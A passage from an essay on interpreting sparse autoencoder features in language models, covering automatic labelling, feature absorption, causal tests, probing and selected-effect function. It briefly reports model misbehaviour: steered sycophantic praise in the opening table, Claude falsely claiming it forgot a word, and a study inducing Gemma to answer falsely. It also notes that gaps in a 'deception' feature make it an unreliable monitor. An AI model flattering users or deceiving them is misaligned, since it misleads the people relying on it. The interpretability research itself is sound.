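| Sycophantic praise | 5 | It called a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a short public announcement, describes the first result more simply: as researchers turn the feature up, the model's replies begin to focus on the bridge.

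This is the best evidence that activation can be a guide to function. The researchers wrote the labels only from text on which the features were active, then steered the model on text where the features were inactive, and the results still fitted the labels. That would be very unlikely if the labels had nothing to do with what the features' directions do in later layers.

But the values in the table are far beyond any the features reach on their own, so the experiments show what a direction can do but not what it normally does. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point about a feature for hatred and slurs, which made Claude write racist text when set to 20 times its maximum activation. They compare this to forcing the model to do something it has been trained to resist. The code feature was active on misspelled variables, division by zero and other bugs in several programming languages,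 but not on misspelled English. They note that this shows only that the feature responds to bugs, and that testing for an effect on behaviour needs different experiments.

### How automatic labelling works

Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so language models now write most labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a widely used procedure:

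1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of web text, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens that activate it.
3. Mark the active tokens, list their activations after each passage, and ask a language model, the explainer, for a short description of the pattern.
4. Give the description to a second model, the scorer, and test how well it can predict the feature's activity on other passages.

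One feature is active in passages containing "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "a return of responsibility". The explainer's label for it begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return".

The scorer can be given three kinds of test. The costs below are for 100,000 features with 100 passages each, using the open model Llama 3.1 70B.

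| Test | The scorer's task | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | Correlation with the real activations | $3,600 or more |
| Detection | Decide which passages activate the feature | Share of correct answers | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in a passage are the right ones | Share of correct answers | $676 |

In simulation, suppose the feature's real activations on the words "were forced to retreat" are 0, 0, 1 and 7, and the scorer, knowing only the label, predicts 0, 2, 0 and 8. The correlation is 0.94, which is high because the scorer put the large value on the right word. In detection, the scorer should answer yes to a passage with "We needed to go back" and no to one with "frozen pizzas, snacks". In fuzzing, the scorer might see "were forced to retreat" with "retreat" marked, which is the correct marking, or with "forced"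 marked, which is incorrect.

Half of the passages in these comparisons activate the feature, so guessing scores about 0.5. In one typical setup, the median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, against 0.51 for random labels. A quarter of the labels scored 0.67 or less on fuzzing. Fuzzing scores also had the highest rank correlation with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

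A label can score well on one test and badly on another. One feature is mostly active on the word "is" in certain sentences, and the explainer labelled it as verbs that link a subject to additional information. This label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise the right verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because the scorer could not identify which sentences would activate the feature. Another label, about web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise web addresses but not predict which parts of them would activate the feature.

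The label also depends on which passages the explainer is given. For a feature related to the word "buffer", the strongest examples led to a label about things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74 on detection. Passages from the whole range of activation led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. So a label that fits a feature's top ten examples may describe only a small part of its activity. For a feature about food, however, the label from the strongest examples scored 0.89 and the label from the whole range scored 0.54, because the weaker examples made it harder for the explainer to identify the pattern.

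Other researchers have adopted the procedure. *Group-SAE* (2024) compares SAEs using detection and fuzzing on 64 random features from each, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and scorer. Paulo and colleagues released labels for several public dictionaries with Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. In 2026 Shone and Dunlap also used automated descriptions of activating text for individual neurons.

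All three tests measure how well a label predicts activation, and a label can pass them without correctly describing the feature's effects. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. They therefore added a fourth test, intervention scoring. The scorer reads text that the model wrote with and without steering, and the score measures how much more probable the steered text makes the label. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test. Some features that look meaningless from their activations are therefore easy to describe by their effects.

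### What a catalogue is good for

The usual alternative to a catalogue is to choose a concept in advance, collect examples with and without it, and look for a direction that separates them. This works only if the researcher guesses the right concept, whereas an SAE doesn't require such a guess. Templeton and colleagues give an example of a wrong guess, involving a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions meaning "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", but the model instead represented whether a piece belonged to the current player or the opponent.

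A catalogue can also turn up a feature nobody was looking for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word. The model can't do this, but it replied that it had. One of the features active just before the reply was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. They write that they might not have predicted the feature's role.

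Training an SAE is expensive, but researchers can then reuse the dictionary for any topic. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million features costs about $200, and testing the labels costs more than writing them. Searching the labels for a feature on a topic such as security flaws then takes one or a few well-chosen prompts.

The catalogue also narrows down which features to test. Zero ablation can have an effect only if the feature is active, and fewer than 300 of the millions of features in the Sonnet dictionaries were active on an average token. Recording activations rules out nearly all the features on a given token before anyone runs an ablation, and labels help researchers decide which of the remaining ones to examine first.

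How strongly a feature activates can be a poor guide to how much it affects the output. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then ablated each active feature to measure how much it favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects concerned Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, all expected steps towards the answer. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten ranked highest by attribution, which needs less computation and estimates each ablation's effect from how sensitive the output is to small changes. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts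 they found no interesting intermediate steps.

So the strongest argument for catalogues is that they help find candidates, much like the defence of ENCODE as a tool for discovery. Templeton and colleagues mostly present their catalogue this way. They write that their results don't show that any feature is useful for safety, only that many plausibly are. They had seen no case where a feature's effects diverged from what its activations suggested, but they list such a divergence among the ways they could be wrong.

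### Labels with hidden exceptions

Even a label that only describes what activates a feature can be wrong in a way that the feature's strongest examples will not reveal. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features that seem to track the first letter of a word. In an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature is active on most words that start with S. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word, and a feature for "short" is active instead.

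This effect, called feature absorption, follows from the penalty on activation. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions of length 1 at right angles, and its vector for the word "short" is their sum. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both features at activation 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the vector exactly on its own at activation √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The SAE therefore lowers its penalty if the "starts with S" feature switches off whenever the word is "short". This works because "short" always starts with S, so a feature for the word can safely include the letter.

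Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE's feature for the more general one developed this kind of gap.

To detect absorption in real models, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read a word's first letter from the residual stream. They then found the SAE features that best tracked each letter and looked for words on which the probe was right but all of those features were inactive. For each such word, they measured how ablating the active features changed the model's answer when asked for the first letter. They counted a case of absorption if two conditions held:

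- One feature's ablation lowered the logit of the correct letter, relative to the average of the others, by at least 1.0 more than any other ablation did.
- That feature's direction partly matched the probe's, with a cosine similarity above 0.025 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

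The label "short" accurately describes when the feature is active, but it leaves out the first-letter information the feature also carries. The feature's direction matches the "starts with S" probe only about a fifth as well as the main S feature's does, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

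Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at a time. The measure used probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed concept or where the main feature is only weakly active. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then attention has copied the letter to a later token.

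Gaps like these are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a labelled feature as an alarm. If a feature labelled "deception" has them, its inactivity is weak evidence that the model is being honest. Detection and fuzzing may miss the gaps, because randomly chosen passages seldom contain the exceptions.

### Dictionaries with nested levels

One response is to change how SAEs learn. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts its features in a fixed order. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains, the first few features must rebuild the vector on their own, then a larger group that includes them must, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss is the sum of the errors at every level.

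This penalizes absorption. Suppose the smallest group contains "starts with S" but not "short". On the word "short", whose vector has squared length 2 in the example above, the group has an error of 1 if the S feature is active and 2 if it is not. Switching the S feature off no longer helps, because no other feature in that group can represent its part of the vector. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this in a toy model adapted from Chanin and colleagues. An ordinary SAE showed absorption, and a Matryoshka SAE of the same size did not.

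The design also helps on real models. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had substantially less absorption than other designs and reconstructed the model's activity about as well. But Matryoshka SAEs take more computation to train, and two training runs may still produce different features. The nested objective also doesn't ensure by itself that the general concept comes first. *HiPACE* (2026) derives that result mathematically only by adding an assumption about the data or about how training proceeds.

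## The case for requiring an effect on the model's output

A Matryoshka SAE may produce tidier features than an ordinary SAE, but its training objective still has no term for how later layers use them. Many researchers therefore want a further test before accepting that a feature does something. On the strictest view, a feature has a function only if altering it changes the model's behaviour in the way we would predict from its label.

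The second half of that condition matters because ablating almost any active feature changes some output probabilities a little. If ablating a feature labelled "food" makes the model worse at punctuation but leaves its sentences about food unchanged, the feature has an effect, but the label misdescribes it. In the terms of the genome dispute, the condition concerns causal-role function, and the label names the capacity that the feature should contribute to. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the label as a claim, and looks for evidence in the feature's activations, in whether the pattern holds on new data, and in the results of interventions.

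### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Let x again be the vector at one place in the model, and M(x) some measure of the output when the remaining layers run on x, such as the log-probability of a certain word. Let D be a set of inputs on which the model shows the behaviour that the label describes. A feature's necessity is the average loss from ablating it:

necessity = average over D of [M(x) − M(x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ)]

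Sufficiency needs a different set of inputs, D₀, on which the behaviour is absent. It is the average gain from adding the feature at some strength α:

sufficiency = average over D₀ of [M(x + αdᵢ) − M(x)]

Both numbers can be large for an uninteresting reason, which is that the intervention damages the model in general. Specificity guards against this by comparing the change in the target measure with the changes in measures that the label says nothing about:

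specificity = |change in M| / average |change in unrelated measures|

Suppose that ablating the food feature lowers the log-probability of food words by 0.6 and shifts that of unrelated words by 0.05 on average. The feature's specificity is the ratio of these two effects, 0.6/0.05 = 12. If the unrelated words also shifted by 0.6, the ratio would be 1. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) applies this kind of ratio to SAEs whose true features are known, and treats a value near 1 as indistinguishable from collateral damage.

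A feature can pass a test of sufficiency but fail a test of necessity if other features have the same effect. The reverse can happen if the feature works only in combination with others.

Researchers therefore also test sets of features. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how a small open model, Pythia-70M, chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They looked for a circuit, a set of connected features that accounts for the choice. For a circuit C, let M(C) be the average of the measure when everything outside C stays at its mean value, and let M(∅) be the same average with an empty circuit. Then

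faithfulness = (M(C) − M(∅)) / (M(full model) − M(∅))

If the full model favours the right verb by 3.0, the empty circuit favours it by 0.5 and C favours it by 2.5, the faithfulness of C is (2.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Faithfulness measures a form of sufficiency. To measure necessity, Marks and colleagues calculate the same ratio for everything except C, and a result near zero means the model cannot do the task without C.

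Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. Removing a few nodes eliminated the performance, but hundreds of neurons had to be removed to have the same effect. The comparison somewhat favours the SAEs, because some of the nodes represent their reconstruction errors, which can contain a lot of unexplained activity.

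### Activation times alignment

A simple case explains why activation alone is a poor guide to these effects. Suppose an output score is a linear readout of the vector, s = u · x, where u is fixed. Ablating feature i subtracts fᵢ(x)dᵢ from x, so the score falls by

fᵢ(x) × (u · dᵢ)

The first factor is the feature's activation, and the second is the alignment of its direction with the output. The second factor can be greater than 1 because u can have any length.

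| Feature | Activation | Alignment | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Feature A is 16 times as active as B but has less than a tenth of B's effect. If the score is a token's logit and the other logits stay the same, ablating A lowers the odds of that token by about 8 percent, and ablating B lowers them by 63 percent. Someone who sorted the features by activation would study A first.

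Later layers are not linear, but they are approximately linear for small changes. The alignment then becomes a gradient, the rate at which M changes with the feature's activation. The effect of ablation is roughly the activation times this gradient. Templeton and colleagues ranked features by this estimate, which they call attribution.

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used it to choose features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The researchers kept only the questions about short passages that the model answered correctly, so its score without ablation was 100 percent. They then ablated the top features from two rankings. The figures are the percentage of answers that still matched the reference exactly.

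| Features ablated | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 |
| 30 | 75.4 | 37.8 |

Ablating ten features from the bottom of either ranking left the score above 98 percent. Templeton and colleagues had seen the same contrast on their prompt about Kobe Bryant, but this experiment covers a whole dataset.

Controlling the model was harder than disrupting it. Shu and colleagues also replaced the top ten features for one question with those for another question about the same passage, to see if the model would answer the second question instead. It did in 8.0 percent of cases with the gradient ranking and 4.6 percent with the activation ranking.

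### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the text the model is reading, from output features, which mainly influence what it writes. To score a feature, they first use the logit lens, which compares the feature's direction with the unembedding, to find the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most.

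To compute the input score, the researchers take passages on which the feature is strongly active and pick the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are among the 20.

The output score comes from an intervention. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature. Among the 20 tokens, they find the one that the model now ranks highest, with rank r and probability p, and calculate

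P = (1 − r / vocabulary size) × p

The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. Because the vocabulary is very large, P is almost equal to a token's probability when the token is near the top of the ranking.

One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an input score of 0 but an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fairly natural sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

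The "primary" feature seems to represent the word the model has just read, which naturally makes "school" more likely rather than making the model write "primary". A low output score means only that a feature does not promote the tokens its direction points to. Similarly, a feature with an input score of 0 may still be active on a clear pattern in the text and promote different words.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of each model and close to zero in the last third, while output scores followed the opposite pattern. Both scores tended to be low in the layers between, and few features scored high on both.

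Selecting features by output score made steering more effective. The researchers counted how often the 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular because the output score and the count both depend on those 20 tokens. The results on AxBench, a separate steering benchmark, are therefore more informative. AxBench combines ratings of whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

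| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, new run, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper's reported two- to threefold improvement is relative to AxBench's published figures. Compared with the new run, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The selected average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the test. Asking the model for the concept still worked much better.

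Later work supports the general point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that, for several steering methods and tasks, the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it. But *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) notes that existing ways of selecting features generally do not distinguish features for abstract concepts from features for particular tokens. A feature can pass a steering test merely because it makes one word more likely.

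### Predicting a feature's role from the weights

The logit lens uses only the weights of the SAE and the model, so it needs no text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) extend this idea to four connections, then use ablation to check the predicted effects.

- The encoder vector and the model's input embeddings indicate which tokens activate the feature.
- The feature's direction and the unembedding indicate which tokens it promotes.
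- The direction and the next layer's query weights indicate how the feature changes what a token looks for in earlier text.
- The direction and the next layer's key weights indicate how it changes the attention that later tokens pay to this one.

The last two connections can show a role that a list of words would not, because a feature may direct attention without promoting any recognisable token.

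Liu and Deng judge a feature's connection to the output by the tokens it promotes most. They call the feature "semantic" if those tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and stand out clearly from the rest. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B qualify. That share depends on the thresholds, much as ENCODE's coverage did. For the 9B model, it ranges from 50 percent with the loosest settings tested to 10 percent with the strictest.

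An experiment tested the predictions on up to 100 semantic features from each of 16 layers across Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It paired each one with a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position in the same text and had a direction of similar length. It then ablated each feature and measured the change in the logit of the token that the semantic feature should promote most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features, depending on the layer, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for non-semantic ones. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs.

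So the weights predict quite well which token an ablation will affect. But the test used text on which the semantic feature was most active, and the pairs were matched for the length of their directions, not for activation. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the semantic feature's stronger activation. The partner features were also tested on a token chosen for the semantic feature, so a small effect on that token does not mean they have no role.

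The results also supported the attention predictions. Ablating features predicted from the weights to strongly shape what a token attends to had a median effect on attention at least 43 times as large as ablating their partners.

### Information that a model contains but may not use

The argument is older than SAEs. In the late 2010s, researchers often studied language models by training probes to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. When a probe succeeded, they tended to conclude that the model represented the property, and sometimes that the model used it.

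Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, questioned the first conclusion. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always have tag 17, and trained probes to predict these tags. No language model could have learned such tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them itself. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

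A probe with a hidden layer identified parts of speech with 97.3 percent accuracy from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. It also reached 92.8 percent on the control task's random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent, for a selectivity of 26 points. The two probes identified parts of speech almost equally well, but the first probe's accuracy was much weaker evidence about ELMo. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a standard baseline.

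High selectivity doesn't show that the model uses the property. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words in a sentence, uses a property by removing it from the model's vectors. They trained a linear probe on the vectors, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they checked how well BERT could still predict words. Before any removal, it was right about 94 percent of the time.

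| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

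A probe could find the boundaries of phrases fairly well, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample. The random control is essential because removing information about the 45 parts of speech meant deleting 585 directions, and deleting that many random directions was already very damaging.

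Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the argument to SAE features. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true. From layer 20, they took a probe direction w that separates true statements from false ones. They then ranked the SAE's 16,384 features once by alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, and once by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

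The researchers then ablated equally large groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

| Features ablated | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| High in the probe ranking only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model always gave a valid answer, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown. Ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as ablating the shared features, but changed fewer answers. In a run of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, so the shared features did not work as a switch for honesty.

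A further comparison limits how the paper's title can be interpreted. In sets of 16, the features highest in the gradient ranking alone flipped 5.4 percent of answers, no better than the 6.1 percent for those highest in the probe ranking. When the researchers instead chose features by their contribution to the probe's reading, which depends on both alignment and activation, the figure rose to 17.6 percent. Deleting the entire probe direction flipped 18.1 percent. These results are what one would expect from a linear readout, since both of the weak rankings left activation out. The probe did contain useful information about causes, at least for this one model, layer and task.

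### Training SAEs for causal relevance

If features with clear labels can lack the expected effects, researchers can either test the features after training or change what the SAE learns. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) argue for changing what the SAE learns. They trained small transformers on artificial languages with known rules, so they could specify exactly which variables a model should track.

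One language consists of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before the numbers it applies to. To finish a sequence correctly, the model has to track how many more expressions it needs. One SAE feature was active exactly when one more was needed. The researchers held this feature at its maximum, at zero and at the negative of its maximum while the model completed several sequences. In the four examples they list, the model needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions and produced exactly that many every time. In a second language, a simplified English, they found a feature that was active only on adjectives. Varying it had almost no effect on the mix of words or on how often the sentences were grammatical.

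They then added a third term to the SAE's training objective:

loss = reconstruction error + α × sparsity penalty + β × causal loss

The causal loss compares pairs of tokens from the same sequence that have similar feature activations. If the SAE mixes 70 percent of one token's activations with 30 percent of the other's, the model's output should be close to a 70–30 mix of its outputs for the two tokens. The causal loss is the squared difference between the actual output and that mix. This rewards features that change the output smoothly and predictably.

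With the new term, strengthening the adjective feature led the model to write more nouns, as expected in a language where adjectives always come before nouns. But the sentences also became much less grammatical as the mix of words changed. The method found such features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, whose next word doesn't depend on their position in the sentence, and it found none in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues explain that the causal loss favours nearly linear effects, whereas counting and matching brackets rely on attention, which isn't linear. An SAE trained this way may miss features that the model uses in more complicated ways. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept.

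### What a missing effect can tell us

The main objection to this view is that a feature's effect depends on the measure M and the set of inputs, which each formula above requires. A feature with no effect on one measure may have a large effect on another. In the linear readout, replacing u with the vector for a different token could give feature A a larger effect than feature B.

In the main amnesic probing test, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, so that BERT had to infer it from context, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3 percent. The effect of removing phrase-end information is small, but it was absent in the main test. Averages can also hide large differences between words. With the target word hidden, removing information about the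 12 parts of speech cut accuracy from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns.

SAE features vary in the same way. Marks and colleagues found that Pythia-70M used largely the same features for agreement across a prepositional phrase ("near the cars") and across a relative clause ("that the managers like"). These features overlapped less with those for simple sentences, so a researcher who tested only simple sentences could miss features that matter in longer ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that a feature can contribute coherently without always pushing the output in the same direction. Averaging its effect on a single word over many contexts could then give a result near zero.

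The form of the intervention also matters. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered with features whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI. The text switched to a contemplative voice in one model and to a collective "we" in another. They recommend trying a range of strengths, groups of features and random directions before labelling a feature. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour it was tied to, probably because other features carried the same behaviour. The paper therefore relies on steering in both directions.

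A null result may also occur because the researcher deleted only one copy of the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a model that stores the same value y twice, as (y, y). A probe reads the first number, and the researcher deletes it, leaving (0, y). If the model reads the second number, its answers don't change, even though it still depends on y. When Jiang deleted a single direction in real models and trained new probes, the probes recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. Deleting all the directions that a linear probe could use reduced two pretrained models' accuracy on the task by 71 and 89 percent of its original level, while deleting equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent. A null result from deleting one direction therefore shows that the model can do without that direction on those inputs, but the model may still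 need the information.

These are good reasons not to call a feature useless after one failed test, but they don't justify keeping a label whose specific prediction has failed. If a feature is labelled as making the model write about food, and neither ablating nor steering it changes how the model writes about food, then the label is wrong about the effect, whatever else the feature may do. Proponents of the feature could keep trying other behaviours and inputs, but with enough attempts some small effect will almost certainly turn up, and the requirement would then be nearly as easy to satisfy as ENCODE's definition of function. To avoid this, researchers can state the expected effect and the relevant inputs before the test, and require a larger effect than a random direction of the same size produces.

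## The case for asking whether training produced the feature

Ablating a feature and comparing the result with ablating a random direction helps establish that the feature has an effect, but not why the feature is there. Suppose that ablating a feature makes a model slightly worse at rhyming. Training may have produced the feature because the feature helped the model predict rhymes, or the feature may be a side effect of something else that training produced. The ablation would give the same result in both cases.

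A third view therefore borrows the selected-effect concept from biology. On this view, a feature is functional only if one of its effects explains why training produced or kept it. For example, a feature that is active on plural subjects qualifies if training strengthened it because it helped the model predict plural verbs.

This view requires two kinds of evidence. The first is that the feature's activity exceeds what is found in an untrained system, since some activity appears without training. The second is that the excess exists because of what the feature does. Most experiments so far, in both genomes and networks, concern the first kind.

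### How training could give a feature a function

Philosophers have applied a similar idea to a different question, whether anything inside a language model can be about the world. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from theories of how brain states come to represent things. In these theories, one ingredient of representation is information, which smoke carries about fire because fire causes it. But carrying information is not enough, because a representation can be wrong about what it represents and smoke cannot be wrong about fire.

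Many theories therefore also consider a state's history. Natural selection favoured certain cells in the visual cortex because their activity matched edges in the scene. Detecting edges is now their function, so a response when there is no edge is an error. Learning can give a state a function in the same way. A later version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* bases its argument on two conditions from teleosemantic theories, which explain what a state represents partly by its function.

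Whether a feature has a function affects how it should be labeled. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is weakly active on other bridges. That activity is an error if the feature's function is to track the Golden Gate Bridge. If the feature has no function, the other bridges are just more things that activate it, and the label should mention them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish between a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, and broader functions it may serve by doing so. They doubt that next-token prediction can connect a model's internal states to the world, because success depends only on whether the model predicts the right token. They see more promise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the first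 model to score well on those predictions. Success then depends partly on facts outside the text, so the model acquires the function of producing true statements and fails at it when it writes something false. They add that examples in a prompt can temporarily set a similar standard without changing any weights.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) disagrees about the internal states. He finds it implausible that language models are sources of the kind of meaning thoughts have, and argues that their words are meaningful because they belong to a language that already exists. One theory he uses, Ruth Millikan's, also relies on functions, but these are the functions of words. On his account, the word "food" in a model's output could be meaningful even if no state inside the model is about food.

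Researchers who study features can avoid much of this dispute by asking whether training kept a feature for one of its effects, which is an easier question than whether the feature is about, say, food in the world. Predicting the next token may be too narrow a function to connect a model to the world, but it is enough to give a feature for plural subjects a function inside the model.

### Whether gradient descent is a kind of selection

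Natural selection needs a population, and training usually has only one network. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) nevertheless counts stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, as cumulative selection acting on a network's parameters. In its simplest form, each training step changes every weight w by the rule

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's error on a random batch of data, ∂L/∂w is how fast that error changes with w, and η is a small step size.

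One objection is that selection works on random variation, whereas the gradient directs changes to the weights. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* replies that counting biased search as selection does little harm, and compares it with selective breeding. The comparison is loose, since breeders choose which animals reproduce but not which mutations occur. But selected-effect function requires that an effect explain why something is there, not that the variation be random, and gradient descent connects effects to changes directly. For a small step, changing one weight by this rule changes the error by about −η × (∂L/∂w)², and a weight with no effect on the error has a gradient of zero, so the step doesn't change it.

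The same is not true of features, because they share weights. Suppose that one weight w sets the strength of two features, with activations w × a and w × b, where a and b depend on the text. The first feature helps the model predict words, and no later layer uses the second. Training raises w from 0.1 to 2 because the first feature improves predictions, and both features become 20 times as active. Training caused the second feature's increase, but not because of anything that feature does. The increase is a side effect, like the sound a heart makes when it pumps blood.

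A researcher could tell the two features apart by training the model again without the supposed benefit. If a feature exists because it helps predict plural verbs, it should be weaker or absent in a copy whose training ignored errors on those verbs. Retraining takes a lot of compute for a large model but is practical for a small one. Comparing saved copies from different stages of training takes less compute, and it can at least show whether a feature grew stronger before or after later layers began to use it.

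### Activity in DNA that never evolved

It is easier to measure how much activity appears without any selection, and biologists have done so by putting artificial DNA into living cells.

In *Synthetic reversed sequences reveal default genomic states*, Camellato, Brosh and colleagues (2024) reversed the order of the bases in a stretch of about 101,000 around the human gene *HPRT1*. This removed the gene and the sites that evolved to control it, but kept the proportions of bases and the repeats. The reversed sequence still has thousands of possible binding sites for transcription factors, since such short sequences also arise by chance. The researchers put the natural and reversed versions into yeast and mouse embryonic stem cells.

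In yeast, both versions were active along their whole length, with about three times as many transcription start sites per 100,000 bases as yeast's own genome. The researchers chose eight of these sites, four in each version, and inserted next to each one a gene that yeast needs to grow without the nutrient histidine. The yeast grew in all eight cases. Accidental activity can therefore be strong enough to run a working gene. Steering experiments call for the same caution because they don't show how a direction arose.

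In mouse cells, the natural version worked normally, but the reversed version was silent. Sequencing detected zero to four RNA fragments from the reversed version, compared with a typical 10 to 30 from gene-free stretches of mouse DNA of similar length. Reversal had created many extra CG pairs (a C followed by a G), which attract a chemical mark associated with silencing. When the researchers built a version without CG pairs, the mark disappeared but the DNA stayed silent.

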